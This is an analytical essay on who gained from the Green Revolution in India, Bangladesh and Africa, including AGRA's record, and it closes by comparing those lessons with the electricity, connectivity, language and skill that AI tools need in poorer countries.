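The starting date also makes small farmers' gains look larger relative to those of large farmers. Hazell and Ramasamy write that large farmers had already adopted HYVs widely by 1973–74, which is hard to reconcile with the HYVs' 13 percent share of the rice area. Whichever varieties they grew, large farms already had yields a third higher than those of small farms. The surveys therefore missed any earlier gains by large farmers and recorded those of small farmers as they caught up. Nearly half of the increase in small farmers' incomes came from wages, and their income from farming rose by 52 percent, compared with 24 percent for large farmers.

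Even so, it is hard to find any sign here of small farmers losing out in the way critics had predicted. John Harriss, an anthropologist who did his own fieldwork in the district in 1972–73 and returned in 1983–84, largely agreed with the survey's findings. The safest conclusion comes from the model, in which small and large farmers gained by about the same proportion.

### Farm size over three decades

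A ten-year comparison could still miss slower changes. In *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, Chandio and Bevis (2026) follow more than 5,000 Indian farm households from 1971 to 1999, using ARIS-REDS, a survey that deliberately includes many large farms. The economist Amitrajeet Batabyal (2025) explains in a summary of the work, *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*, that the interviews took place in 1971, 1982 and 1999 and that the main measure of productivity is revenue per acre.

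In 1971 and 1982, the smaller the farm, the more it earned per acre. This "inverse relationship" is common in poor countries, and the usual explanation is that families work their own land more intensively than hired labourers do. By 1999 the relationship had become U-shaped. The smallest farms still earned a lot per acre and farms of around two hectares earned the least, but the largest farms earned more per acre than they had before.

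Foster and Rosenzweig (2017), in *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?*, attribute this shape to the costs of hiring labour and the capacity of machines. A two-hectare farm may be too big for one family to work and too small to make full use of a tractor.

Chandio and Bevis think the HYVs caused much of the change. Comparing districts in the same state and year, they find a more pronounced U where HYVs had spread further. As the new seeds spread, large farms also hired more workers and bought more machinery than medium-sized ones. But the evidence that HYVs caused the change is the weakest part of the study. Batabyal first wrote that the results "strongly suggest" the link, but six months later, in *What Did The Green Revolution in India Do To Farm Size-Productivity Relationship?* (2026), called the statistical evidence "relatively weak".

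If the link is real, the seed may have been scale-neutral, but the machines farmers bought alongside it favoured large farms. That advantage would have emerged long after everyone had adopted the seed, so studies that stopped in the early 1980s would have missed it. Those who lost ground were mostly farmers with medium-sized holdings, who had not been the critics' main concern.

Small farmers did well per acre, but an acre or two does not provide much income. Chandio and Bevis also find that the Green Revolution may have made the smallest farms less likely to grow into medium-sized ones. *Farming on the Margin* (2024) finds that districts that adopted more HYVs ended up with more very small farms, but no more large ones. It suggests this happened because higher yields let families divide small holdings further. Critics had instead predicted that small farmers would be bought out en masse.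 But in the paper's simulation of India as a whole, food would have cost more without the new seeds, and even more people would have ended up on tiny farms.

### Schooling

Farmers also differed in how well they could use the seeds. The new varieties required decisions about doses and timing that earlier generations had not faced, and farmers who could read and calculate presumably made better ones. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, used surveys that followed the same Indian households over time and found that the returns to primary schooling rose during the Green Revolution, particularly where farming was growing fastest. They also found that families responded by investing more in school.

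Education was therefore another complement to the seed, and this favoured families who already had some schooling. It also favoured families with land, because landless labourers did not choose seed or fertiliser, and little work outside farming rewarded schooling. In a later lecture, Rosenzweig argued that poor landless households in India had reason to cut back on their children's education early in the Green Revolution, even where incomes were growing. The government's school building tended to offset this, but only partly.

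### Tenants and labourers

The critics' prediction about sharecroppers did not come true in Bangladesh, which had many of them. In the 1987–88 survey, 66 percent of tenants and 68 percent of owners grew the new rices, and by 2000–01 the figures were 69 and 72 percent. These figures cannot rule out eviction, because a tenant who had lost his land would no longer be counted, but Orr reports that big farmers had increased the area they rented out. As the arithmetic above shows, a sharecropper on poor terms kept much less of the gain than an owner did, but he still kept some, which helps explain why tenants adopted the new rices. Sharecropping was rare in North Arcot, so the evidence from there adds little.

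How labourers fared depended largely on machines and on what other work they could find. HYVs in North Arcot needed about 5 to 10 percent more labour per hectare than local varieties, for tasks such as applying fertiliser and harvesting the larger crop. But farmers were also buying electric pumps and threshers, and total labour on the average rice farm fell by 4 percent between 1973–74 and 1983–84, which would support the critics if field jobs were the only measure.

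Real wages rose by about 20 percent for the main tasks that men did and about half as much for women. Members of large-farm households had stopped doing paid work on other people's land, which left more of that work for landless labourers. Local businesses and dairying also provided jobs, and some workers had moved away. Higher farm incomes probably created some of those jobs, since farmers spend money locally, but a government dairy scheme and migration had other causes. Hayami and Ruttan (1984) argue more generally in *The Green Revolution* that rural incomes can grow quickly only if demand for labour outside farming grows too.

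Results varied widely in two other places that Hazell and Ramasamy cite. In the Muda River region of Malaysia, landless rice workers' real income per head rose by 97 percent between 1967 and 1974, even as tractors took over the ploughing. A new irrigation scheme opened in the same period, so the seeds account for only part of that rise. Landowners gained even more. In the Indian Punjab, farmers hired more labour but real wages stayed the same.

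### Irrigated and rain-fed regions

The gap between regions was wider and lasted longer than the gap between large and small farms. A small farmer in Punjab could copy a large neighbour within a few seasons, but farmers on dry or deeply flooded land often had no neighbour whose methods were worth copying. Prahladachar reports a study of 27 rice-growing areas in India after about ten years of the official HYV programme. The new rices covered more than half the rice land in only three of them. The reasons included unreliable irrigation and a lack of credit and of varieties that suited the local season.

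In Bangladesh, irrigated rice took up less land than rain-fed rice but provided most of the growth in output, while rain-fed rice provided only a fifth. National breeders put more of their own crosses into rain-fed rice for the main wet season than into irrigated rice, for which they could often use lines from IRRI. This *adaptation*, or changing a technology to suit local conditions, took a long time. Their first big success on shallow-flooded land, BR11, came out in 1980, and because of it rain-fed output grew faster than irrigated output during the 1980s. Thirty years of breeding produced no new variety for deeply flooded land.

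Wheat helped small farmers in Bangladesh, who had needed a suitable crop more than irrigation. Between 1975 and 1981 the area under wheat grew from 100,000 to over 600,000 hectares, nearly all of it semi-dwarf, and most farmers grew it on rain or on moisture left in the soil. The average grower planted half a hectare, and families ate about half the crop. Byerlee and Harrington stress that fertiliser was the only major input these farmers had to buy.

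Farmers outside the favoured regions could also lose in absolute terms, because they sold into the same markets. In North Arcot, the price of rice fell by 13 percent between 1973–74 and 1983–84. After a fall of that size, a farmer has to harvest about 15 percent more to earn the same revenue, and one whose yields have not changed earns 13 percent less on whatever he sells. Mantell, reporting for SciDev.Net on a broad international assessment of the Green Revolution, writes that some farmers lost income this way. The critics were right to be pessimistic about this, though their pessimism applies more to whole regions than to small farmers as a class.

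### Cheaper food

The same fall in prices helped anyone who bought more grain than they sold, including townspeople, landless labourers and many of the smallest farmers. Poor households gain most relative to their income because they spend a larger share of it on staple food. Byerlee and Harrington found that wheat prices in India and Mexico had fallen considerably over two decades relative to the price of imported wheat, and that poorer Indians in particular were eating more wheat compared with other cereals.

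In North Arcot, buyers seem to have received a good part of the gain. Rice yields rose by about half between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, but the average margin per hectare, after subtracting costs such as fertiliser and hired labour, showed little trend in real terms from 1972–73 to 1982–83. Rice prices barely kept up with inflation, and costs rose. Farmers still did better with high-yielding varieties than with local ones, so they had good reason to keep planting them even when their margins weren't growing.

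Hazell (2003) writes that between 50 and 65 percent of rural Indians were below the poverty line before the mid-1960s, and about a third by 1993. He attributes much of the steady decline to agricultural growth and cheaper food. These causes are broader than the new seeds alone, but early studies that compared large and small farmers left out cheaper food. Through cheaper food, a labourer who never worked with high-yielding varieties could have gained more from them, relative to his income, than the farmer who employed him.

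### What whole countries gained

Local surveys cannot add up gains that spread through prices, migration and trade. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender tried to measure the total effect on developing countries in two steps. They first dated the release of HYVs for each crop and compared the yields of crops that had them with the yields of crops that did not have them yet. For some crops, the new varieties raised yield growth by as much as 1.3 percentage points a year. They then estimated how much each country stood to gain from what it was growing before the Green Revolution:

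Predicted gain = sum over all crops of (crop's earlier share of farm output × yield gain for that crop)

Suppose that high-yielding varieties raise wheat yields by 60 percent and cassava yields by 10 percent. A country whose farm output is four-fifths wheat and one-fifth cassava has a predicted gain of 50 percent, and one with the opposite mix has a predicted gain of 20 percent. Neither figure depends on how well the country was governed or how fast it was already growing, so if countries with higher predicted gains went on to grow faster, the seeds are a likely cause.

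Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have reduced income by 17 percent, or $1,273 per person in 2010 after adjusting for local prices. In the least developed countries the loss would have been $392. That figure is smaller partly because incomes there are lower, so it doesn't by itself show that the seeds helped those countries proportionally less. Countries that depended on cassava and sorghum did have less to gain, however, because those crops gained less from high-yielding varieties than wheat and rice did, and gained later.

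About a fifth of the estimated effect on income comes from lower birth rates, which left more people of working age for each dependant. Gollin and colleagues suggest that income per person in the developing world might be half its present level if the Green Revolution had never happened, but stress how uncertain this is. Their income figures do not account for pollution or depleted groundwater. The figures are also national averages, and the method assigns every country the same yield gain for a given crop, so it cannot show how much a country lost by lacking irrigation or credit.

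### Large farmers, small farmers and everyone else

Large farmers in well-watered regions gained first and gained the most money. Small farmers in those regions usually reached the same rate of adoption within five to fifteen years, and their incomes seem to have grown by a similar proportion, provided they could get water and credit. Medium-sized Indian farms may have fallen behind later, as machinery spread. Tenants in Bangladesh adopted about as often as owners did. Labourers did well where other employers competed for them, and nearly everyone who bought grain benefited from lower prices. The clearest losers were farmers who sold grain from land that the new varieties did not suit.

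Differences between neighbouring farmers therefore give only modest support to Mousa's warning that a delay can lock in early adopters' advantages. Differences between regions support it much more strongly. A farmer could adopt a neighbour's seed in a season or two, but irrigation and varieties for difficult land took decades, and some places never got them.

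## What happened when governments supplied the missing inputs?

India tried supplying the inputs together before it had the new seeds. After a very poor grain harvest in 1957–58, the government asked the Ford Foundation for help, and in April 1959 a team of American and Indian specialists finished what became known as the Food Crisis Report. Fertiliser and trained staff were scarce, so the team recommended concentrating them on wheat and rice in the areas likely to respond best. This led to the Intensive Agricultural District Programme, or Package Programme, in 1960. Its planners wanted farmers to get better seed, fertiliser, credit and advice together, and to sell the harvest at a price that made the spending worthwhile.

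### India's package districts

Malone and Johnson (1971) helped design the plan and describe it in *The Intensive Agricultural Development Program in India*. Local staff would draw up a simple plan for each farm and teach the farmer the new methods. State governments would get fertiliser and credit to the villages on time, and the central government would ensure adequate prices. All farmers could take part, including tenants and smallholders. The programme began in one district in each of seven states, with about 1.1 million farmers in total. By 1962 it covered 15 districts with 2.6 million farms, averaging about 2.5 hectares each.

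The first seven districts were Aligarh, Ludhiana, Pali, Raipur, Shahabad, Tanjore and West Godavari, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (1962), the upper house of India's parliament. States looked for districts with good irrigation, little risk of flooding, and working cooperatives and village councils. Ministers told the Lok Sabha (1965), the lower house, that states used similar tests for water and natural hazards when choosing areas for another farming programme.

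In the programme's first seven districts, 46 percent of cropland had some irrigation, compared with 19 percent nationally in 1963–64, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The government was adding fertiliser and credit where more of the land was already irrigated. That was sensible because fertiliser was scarce, but it meant the programme could show little about what such a package would do on dry land.

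Even these favoured districts were short of staff, fertiliser stores and all-weather roads. Cooperatives were supposed to lend to farmers and store fertiliser, but many had hardly any staff. In Tanjore, the best organised district, one village in ten had a suitable store, and in Raipur one in 60. Monsoon rains closed many roads and cut off a third of one district from July to November. Credit improved slowly almost everywhere. The government had promised a minimum price for wheat, but the programme itself gave no specific assurance about prices, according to the 1962 answer in the Rajya Sabha.

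The package also lacked a seed that made good use of fertiliser. Indian breeders had selected wheat and rice to resist disease and grow in poor soils, and Malone and Johnson acknowledge that planners did not realise at first how weakly these varieties would respond to heavy doses of fertiliser. They report considerable progress before the new semi-dwarf varieties came, and say that the package districts then led in adopting them. But nobody followed the participating farms from year to year, so it is hard to tell how much the programme added. Districts with this much irrigation would probably have been among the first to adopt the new varieties anyway.

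### After the new seeds arrived

In 1966 the Indian government launched a national High-Yielding Varieties Programme and imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed. The Reserve Bank of India's series shows how inputs grew around that time. The series' figures for irrigated area count a field twice if the farmer irrigates two crops on it in a year.

| Year | Irrigated area (million hectares) | Fertiliser nutrients (million tonnes) | Area under HYVs (million hectares) |
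|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | 29.7 | 0.54 | – |
| 1966–67 | 32.7 | 1.10 | – |
| 1970–71 | 38.2 | 2.18 | 15.4 |
| 1973–74 | 40.3 | 2.84 | 26.0 |
| 1974–75 | 41.7 | 2.57 | 27.3 |

Fertiliser use quadrupled in seven years, while irrigated area grew by 29 percent. The new seeds were only part of the reason fertiliser use rose, because it had already doubled by 1966–67, when the seeds had barely begun to spread. Supply also fell short of the planners' target of 2.45 million tonnes by 1965–66, and farmers did not use that much until 1971–72.

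In 1974–75, after world fertiliser prices had soared, Indian farmers used almost a tenth less fertiliser than the year before but planted 5 percent more land with HYVs. This fits the Indian trial results, in which fertiliser complemented the new seeds but was not essential to them.

The government also took on some of the risk farmers faced in selling their grain. In 1965 it set up a commission to recommend prices and the Food Corporation of India to buy grain at those prices. Without a guaranteed price, a good regional harvest can push prices so low that farmers cannot repay their fertiliser loans. In 1969 the government nationalised the 14 largest commercial banks, and it later pressed them to open village branches and lend to farmers.

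Much of the new irrigation came from tubewells, narrow drilled wells with a pump, which farmers often paid for themselves. According to India's land-use statistics, tubewells watered about 0.1 million hectares in 1960–61 and 4.5 million in 1970–71. A farmer with a tubewell can water a crop on the day it needs water, which few canals allow. This is the best Indian example of a technology attracting investment in the inputs it needs, though the farmers relied on public loans to pay for the wells and on cheap electricity, which later helped to drain the groundwater.

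According to *Economic Liberalisation and Fertiliser Policies in India*, India's fertiliser policy after the Green Revolution aimed to build up domestic production and keep prices affordable. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reports that fertiliser use rose from 11 kilograms of nutrients per hectare in 1969–70 to 31 kilograms ten years later and 95 by the end of the century. The subsidy began as a way to get farmers started but became very hard to withdraw, and its cost rose much faster than fertiliser use. The central government spent about 5 billion rupees on fertiliser subsidies in 1980–81, 44 billion in 1990–91 and roughly 2.5 trillion in 2022–23, when world prices were exceptionally high. Consumer prices rose about twentyfold over those four decades, so most of the increase was real.

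India's experience cannot show how the new seeds would have done without this support, because no large part of the country got them without it. The sequence is still informative, because the package made slow progress at first, when it came with seeds that responded weakly to fertiliser, and the new seeds later spread quickly where much of the package was already in place.

### Why the early varieties spread so little in Africa

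Sub-Saharan Africa gained little from the first high-yielding varieties, either because farmers lacked irrigation, affordable fertiliser and roads or because the seeds did not suit the region's crops, soils and pests. Governments could address the first problem with subsidies and roads, but the second would require plant breeding.

AgriFocus Africa's *Africa's Green Revolution Falls Short* (2026) puts the irrigated share of cropland at about 3 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 40 percent in Asia. Much of Asia's irrigation came during or after the Green Revolution, so today's figure overstates the original gap. But India's share was already 19 percent in 1963–64, about six times the African share today. Wegayehu Fitawek, an agricultural economist at the University of Pretoria, argues in the same article that Africa's disappointing results show that improved seeds and fertiliser return little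 to farmers who cannot manage water, look after their soil or reach a profitable market, not that the seeds and fertiliser themselves fail.

Breeders' choices are part of the evidence that the seed was unsuited to Africa. Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution*, write that in the 1960s and 1970s national and international programmes tried to take a short cut there by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of slowly breeding new ones from local plants. More suitable varieties appeared only in the 1980s. Many Africans also depended on cassava, millet and sorghum, for which there were hardly any high-yielding varieties at the time.

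Moscona and Sastry, in *Inappropriate Technology*, tested the idea globally by comparing the pests and diseases that attack each crop in different countries. Breeders mostly work on the threats they face at home, so a maize that resists an American insect may have no defence against an African one. Moscona and Sastry found that the less a country's pests resembled those of the countries leading the research, the fewer new varieties reached it and the less it produced. Countries whose pests differed from those at the Green Revolution's breeding centres also gained less from the HYVs. They estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in farm productivity between countries. That is a large share for a single cause, but missing water, fertiliser and roads could still explain much of the rest.

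Both explanations can be true of farmers in the same country. Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, followed maize growers in Kenya to learn why so many did not plant hybrids, even though hybrids greatly raised profits on average. The farmers whose harvests stood to increase most were not using hybrids, and they tended to live where poor roads and distant suppliers made seed and fertiliser expensive to get. Better roads might have led them to plant hybrids. Other farmers switched back and forth between hybrid and ordinary maize, and Suri estimated that they gained nothing from hybrids. Closer suppliers would have helped these farmers little, and pressing them to adopt hybrids would have been a mistake.

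I think unsuitable seed is the stronger explanation for the 1960s and 1970s, since cheap fertiliser could not have produced a good semi-dwarf millet. It explains less after the 1980s, when breeders were producing varieties for African conditions but yields still rose slowly.

### Subsidised fertiliser in Malawi and Zambia

Malawi began subsidising fertiliser and maize seed on a large scale in 2005–06, after a disastrous harvest. *The Malawi Agricultural Input Subsidy Programme* (Dorward and Chirwa, 2011) describes vouchers for cheap maize fertiliser meant for about half the country's farmers. Other governments in the region ran similar schemes.

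In *Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution* (2026), Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, uses national statistics to compare averages for 2004–06 and 2022–24. He covers 13 countries in which the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) concentrated its work, plus Senegal. His index of staple yields combines the main cereals with roots and tubers.

| | Fertiliser use (kg per hectare) | Change in maize yield | Change in staple yields | Change in number of undernourished people |
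|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 AGRA countries | 26 | +40% | +25% | +58% |
| Malawi | at least 50 | +80% | +78% | +61% |
| Zambia | 71 | +14% | +12% | +33% |
| Senegal | 14 | +26% | +73% | −50% |

Malawi's maize harvest grew by 88 percent on only 6 percent more maize land, as supporters of the subsidy had hoped. The failed harvest of 2005 lowers the starting average and so exaggerates the gain, but an 80 percent rise in yield is too large to dismiss for that reason. The number of undernourished people still rose to 4.5 million. Malawi's population grew by more than 60 percent over the period, so the maize harvest per person rose by only about an eighth, and the share of people going hungry changed little.

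Zambia used more fertiliser per hectare than any of the other 12 countries, but its maize yields rose little. Its government spends up to 72 percent of the farm budget on subsidies for a single package of inputs, according to *Twenty Years of the Green Revolution in Africa*, from the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa (AFSA), a long-standing critic of AGRA. A severe drought in 2024 lowers Zambia's final average, but Wise's figures imply that maize yields had risen by only about 23 percent by 2016–18. Farmers produced more maize mostly by planting 82 percent more land with it.

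The contrast with Malawi shows that a national fertiliser target is a poor predictor of harvests. The contrast could come from soils, rainfall, the seeds farmers chose or the quality of the statistics, and national averages cannot show which. *Input Subsidy Programs in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Jayne and Rashid, 2013) reviewed studies of such schemes and concluded that their costs generally exceeded their benefits. It also cited evidence that even in other developing regions, where irrigation was more common and fertiliser cheaper, moving some of the subsidy money into research and infrastructure would have done more to raise growth and reduce poverty.

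### AGRA's first twenty years

The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set up AGRA in 2006 to bring about the Green Revolution that Africa had missed. It aimed to double yields and incomes for 30 million farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020. AGRA paid for plant breeding, helped start local seed companies, trained small shopkeepers to sell seed and fertiliser, and supported village advisers. It also worked with governments on farm policy.

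AGRA spent far less than the governments it advised. AGRA (2022) reported funding of $1 billion over 15 years, or about $3.7 million a year for each of 18 countries. IATP, an American policy institute critical of AGRA, estimated that African governments were spending nearly $1 billion a year on input subsidies, more than twenty times AGRA's grants. Wise therefore presents his assessment as a judgement of the whole strategy of promoting seed and fertiliser, and does not mainly blame AGRA.

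He found that staple yields in the 13 countries grew by 1.2 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent in the 12 years before AGRA. The difference is too small to mean much, but growth plainly did not accelerate. The maize harvest grew by 139 percent, due more to a 71 percent increase in the land planted than to a 40 percent increase in yields. Total cropland expanded by 46 percent. Millet yields fell by 17 percent and cassava yields by 21 percent, and millet and sorghum lost land to other crops.

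Farmers were unlikely to double their yields with the amount of fertiliser they were using. In the Bangladesh rice trials, each of the first 30 kilograms of nitrogen added about 25 kilograms of grain to the yield of a high-yielding variety. At that rate, even 26 kilograms more nitrogen would add roughly 640 kilograms per hectare, well short of a doubling where farmers already harvest more than a tonne. This is only a rough check, because African maize is a different crop on different soils, and maize fields may get more than the average dose. India used a similar amount of fertiliser in the late 1970s, but it had far more irrigation.

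Wise reports that the number of undernourished people in the 13 countries rose by 55 million to 150 million, an increase of 58 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa as a whole the increase was 60 percent, and the population also grew by more than half. The undernourished share of the population fell slightly in most of the 13 countries, though it rose in Kenya, Mali, Nigeria and Uganda. Wise writes in his abstract that the number nearly doubled in the last six years, but his figures imply a rise of about 21 percent. Only the percentage increase since 2006 nearly doubled, from 31 to 58 percent.

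Wise offers Senegal as evidence for a different approach, with less fertiliser and more support for millet and groundnuts. He picked Senegal because it had halved hunger, but a single country chosen for its success cannot show which policy caused it. Senegal also expanded its cropland by 74 percent, more than the AGRA countries did, although Wise counts such expansion as a failure in their case. AFSA, the alliance that criticises AGRA, supported his research, but the crop data come from FAO, so anyone can check the main trends.

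AGRA's own account, Konde's *AGRA calls for a new deal centred on farmer prosperity* (2026), came out two weeks after Wise's. It reports that African cereal yields have risen by about 40 percent since 2005 and that farmers' incomes have doubled, but also that hunger has risen and the gains "have not yet added up to transformation". The 40 percent figure does not contradict Wise's 25 percent, because it leaves out roots and tubers, which did badly. The income claim is weaker. AGRA gave no method for it, according to *Bill Gates promised Africa a farm productivity revolution* (2026), an article from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Wise thinks AGRA mistook farm revenue for income and left out farmers' rising costs.

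Andrew Cox, AGRA's director of strategy, told U.S. Right to Know that there had been progress, though not enough, and blamed conflict, the pandemic and high food and fertiliser prices for much of the rise in malnutrition. These shocks were real, and they make it harder for both critics and supporters to judge AGRA from national trends.

### What farmers could not buy or sell

A better test compares farmers whom AGRA helped with similar farmers whom it did not. AGRA's donors commissioned the research firm Mathematica to run such a test of AGRA's 2017–2021 strategy. In *Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation*, Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues (2021) matched farmers in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Nigeria with comparable neighbours. Elsewhere, they compared changes over time between areas where AGRA worked directly and similar areas where it did not. This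 isolates the effect of AGRA's local work but misses most of the benefit of any national reform that reached both groups.

AGRA clearly improved farmers' access to advice and increased the supply of certified seed. Its work raised maize yields in Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria, but not in Burkina Faso, Kenya or Tanzania. Farmers sold more maize only in Burkina Faso, where yields had not risen, though Mathematica's *Uncovering Insights About Agricultural Transformation in Africa* notes that sales data existed for only three countries. It also reports that the evaluators found no positive effect on food security.

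Blair and colleagues attribute the mixed results to expensive inputs, a lack of buyers and the small amount AGRA spent per farmer. Seed companies, shopkeepers, grain buyers and farmers nearly all said they were desperately short of credit.

AGRA largely accepted this in its formal reply. It said that it did not pay for individual farmers' inputs and had deliberately worked in remote areas, where credit and markets were scarcer. It added that farmers who struggle to sell a surplus have much less reason to invest in better methods. It also cited drought, locusts, the fall armyworm (a caterpillar that eats maize) and the pandemic.

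Unsuited seed can explain only part of these results. AGRA says that its programmes produced 680 improved varieties for local conditions and that companies had brought two-thirds of them to market. It also says that these varieties yield three to five times as much as unimproved ones, but farmers' yields were far below that. The claim may come from trials under good management, like the IR8 figures from 1966, or the new seed may not have reached enough farmers. In AGRA's own surveys in six countries, 49 percent of farmers had adopted improved varieties and 75 percent had adopted fertiliser, so many were using fertiliser on older seed.

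AGRA also left out much of what India had provided. Wise notes that it omitted local irrigation, which he thinks probably did more than anything else to raise harvests in the first Green Revolution. His assessment is good evidence against promoting seed and fertiliser alone on rain-fed land, but not against a full package with water, credit and a guaranteed buyer.

The African case adds two conditions to the Indian one: breeders have to adapt the technology to local conditions before it makes much sense to subsidise the inputs it needs, and farmers have to be able to sell what they grow. At a forum in Kigali in September 2026, AGRA's board chair, Hailemariam Desalegn, still listed poor water control, low-yielding seeds, fragmented markets and limited finance among the obstacles, according to Xinhua's *Africa forum calls for urgent investment, action to transform agri-food systems* (2026).

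## What does an AI system need around it to be useful?

Missing inputs and unsuitable seed both held back Africa's Green Revolution. The World Bank similarly divides the complements that make AI useful into two groups. AI needs *deployment complements*, such as electricity, internet access, capable workers and clear rules, wherever people use it. *Customisation complements*, such as local data and technicians who can adjust a model, adapt AI to a particular place.

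Complements are one of three parts of the framework in *World Development Report 2026*. The second is *capabilities*, meaning what AI can do, such as diagnosing diseases or advising farmers. The World Bank thinks poorer countries could gain a great deal from these capabilities because such work usually takes an expert, and they have few. The third is *concentration*, meaning that a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the best models and the chips and data centres behind them. Other countries therefore depend on suppliers they can't control, but they can use and adapt these models without spending billions to develop their own.

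A trial in Thailand shows why the World Bank gives complements so much weight. Google Health supplied clinics with a tool that checks eye photographs for a complication of diabetes. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took over a minute, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours one day. When the tool rejected a photograph, nurses read the patient's written history and sent the patient home if the disease seemed unlikely. Once the clinics had the diagnostic skill, poor light and low bandwidth limited what they could do instead, which the World Bank calls a moving bottleneck.

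The World Bank treats electricity and connectivity as preconditions, which makes them essential inputs, but it doesn't classify the other complements by whether they are essential. The table does this for eight things a user may need.

| Requirement | Essential input or complement? | Closest farm equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Essential, though a phone needs very little | Controlled water |
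| Network connection | Essential unless the model runs on the device | Irrigation canal |
| Device | Essential, but people can share one | Pump |
| Affordable model | Essential | The seed itself |
| Local data and language | Usually a complement, but essential for people whose only language the model cannot handle | Breeding for local soils and pests |
| User skill | Complement | Schooling |
| Organisation able to act | Complement for a clinic or firm, often unnecessary for someone working alone | Cooperatives that delivered inputs |
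| Goods or services the advice calls for | Essential if the advice is useless without them | Fertiliser, and credit to buy it |

### Power, a signal and a phone

Fewer than half the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, reports that about 35 million people in sub-Saharan Africa gain access each year. But the population grows almost as fast, so the number without power falls by only 5 million a year. At that rate, connecting everyone would take more than a century. In the same region, 78 percent of firms report regular outages, which cost them an average of 8.4 percent of annual sales.

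The electricity a region needs for AI depends on where the computing takes place. A data centre needs steady power day and night, but someone using a model hosted abroad needs only enough to charge a phone. Off-grid solar systems, which provided 55 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's new connections in 2020–22, can do that but can't run a large data centre. The region has 18 percent of the world's people and 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026). This shortage is a severe handicap for building AI there, though it limits the use of AI less.

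Schindler and colleagues put mobile network coverage at 86 percent of the region's population, yet only 38 percent of Africans used the internet in 2024. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites an estimate of 36 percent for 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. The small drop from 2024 may only reflect revised data. The paper also reports that one gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5 percent of average monthly income in 2023, more than twice the United Nations target of 2 percent. Many people therefore have network coverage but can't afford to use it, like farmers who have a canal beside their field but can't afford the water.

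People also need a device to connect with. The World Bank reports that in low-income countries, 63 percent of adults own a mobile phone of any kind, and a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income. In high-income countries, it costs about 4 percent. People can share a phone, as farmers can share a pump, but then each of them has less time to use it.

### What a capable model costs

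Few people in Sierra Leone could have afforded a ChatGPT Plus subscription in 2023. It cost $20 a month, which was 52 percent of the country's monthly GDP per person, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

Occasional users need much less than a subscription. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text. In late 2022, a million tokens from a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20. Two years later they cost 7 cents, according to the World Bank. These prices are for a fixed level of quality, so they don't show what the best model costs today. A bank trying to detect fraud may have to pay for the best model, because criminals will be using up-to-date models too.

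Even when an AI service is cheap, firms in some poorer countries can find it hard to pay for because they struggle to get foreign currency or a credit card that a foreign provider will accept.

### Local data, language and skill

The model must also work well in its users' languages and dialects. In one comparison of language models, accuracy was about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. The World Bank reports that ChatGPT recognised only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. In a test in formal Arabic, replacing a single key term with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent.

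These results go out of date quickly. The World Bank notes that newer models do increasingly well in languages such as Mali's 13 official ones. If that continues, language may soon stop being a barrier to using AI for many people. Breeders took far longer than this to adapt rice to Bangladesh's flooded land.

A model that handles the language well can still give advice better suited to another country. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from richer countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A research group affiliated with the University of Oxford trained a model on British hospital records to identify likely COVID-19 patients, but it did much worse on data from two hospitals in Vietnam, where the patients were different. Seeds bred to resist foreign pests failed in a similar way, but insect damage to maize is easier to notice than a needless laboratory test.

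Users need enough skill to question an AI system's answers. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Spoken answers remove the need to read, but listeners still have to judge whether the advice fits their situation. Among teachers surveyed in five lower-middle-income countries, 77 percent said they had a moderate or high need for training in AI, and 43 percent had received some.

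In one Kenyan trial, an AI business assistant helped firms that were already doing well but worsened the results of weaker ones. The weaker firms were like farmers in the Thai rice trials, where the new seed, when grown without fertiliser, yielded less than the old one. Skill may therefore be essential for some tasks, even if most people can get something useful from a chatbot without training.

### Acting on the answer

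A clinic, school or ministry may have to change how it works before AI helps it much. The World Bank compares this to factories, which could not take full advantage of electricity until they had changed their layouts. Managers have to choose a suitable tool, decide which tasks to give it and train staff to spot its mistakes. Many governments also keep information in scattered PDFs, old computer systems and the memories of their staff, and would have to organise it first. A farmer or teacher working alone can skip most of these steps.

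But acting on the answer may take something the user can't buy. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan maize farmer who describes her problem to an app in Kikuyu and photographs damaged leaves. The app correctly identifies the pest as fall armyworm and recommends a chemical spray she can't afford. She may still lose the crop, even though the power, network, phone, language and diagnosis all worked.

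Expert advice is scarce too. Kenya has about one public farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, while the recommended ratio is one for every 400. In India, government advisers reach only 10 percent of farm households, and farmers with large holdings are 22 times more likely to see one than farmers with less than a hectare. Many Indian farmers rely instead on shopkeepers, who profit from the products they recommend. An app could give small farmers better advice than they get now, but many would struggle to pay for the remedy. Pethe points out that American farmers have crop insurance, soil surveys and a credit system built for them, as well as advisers.

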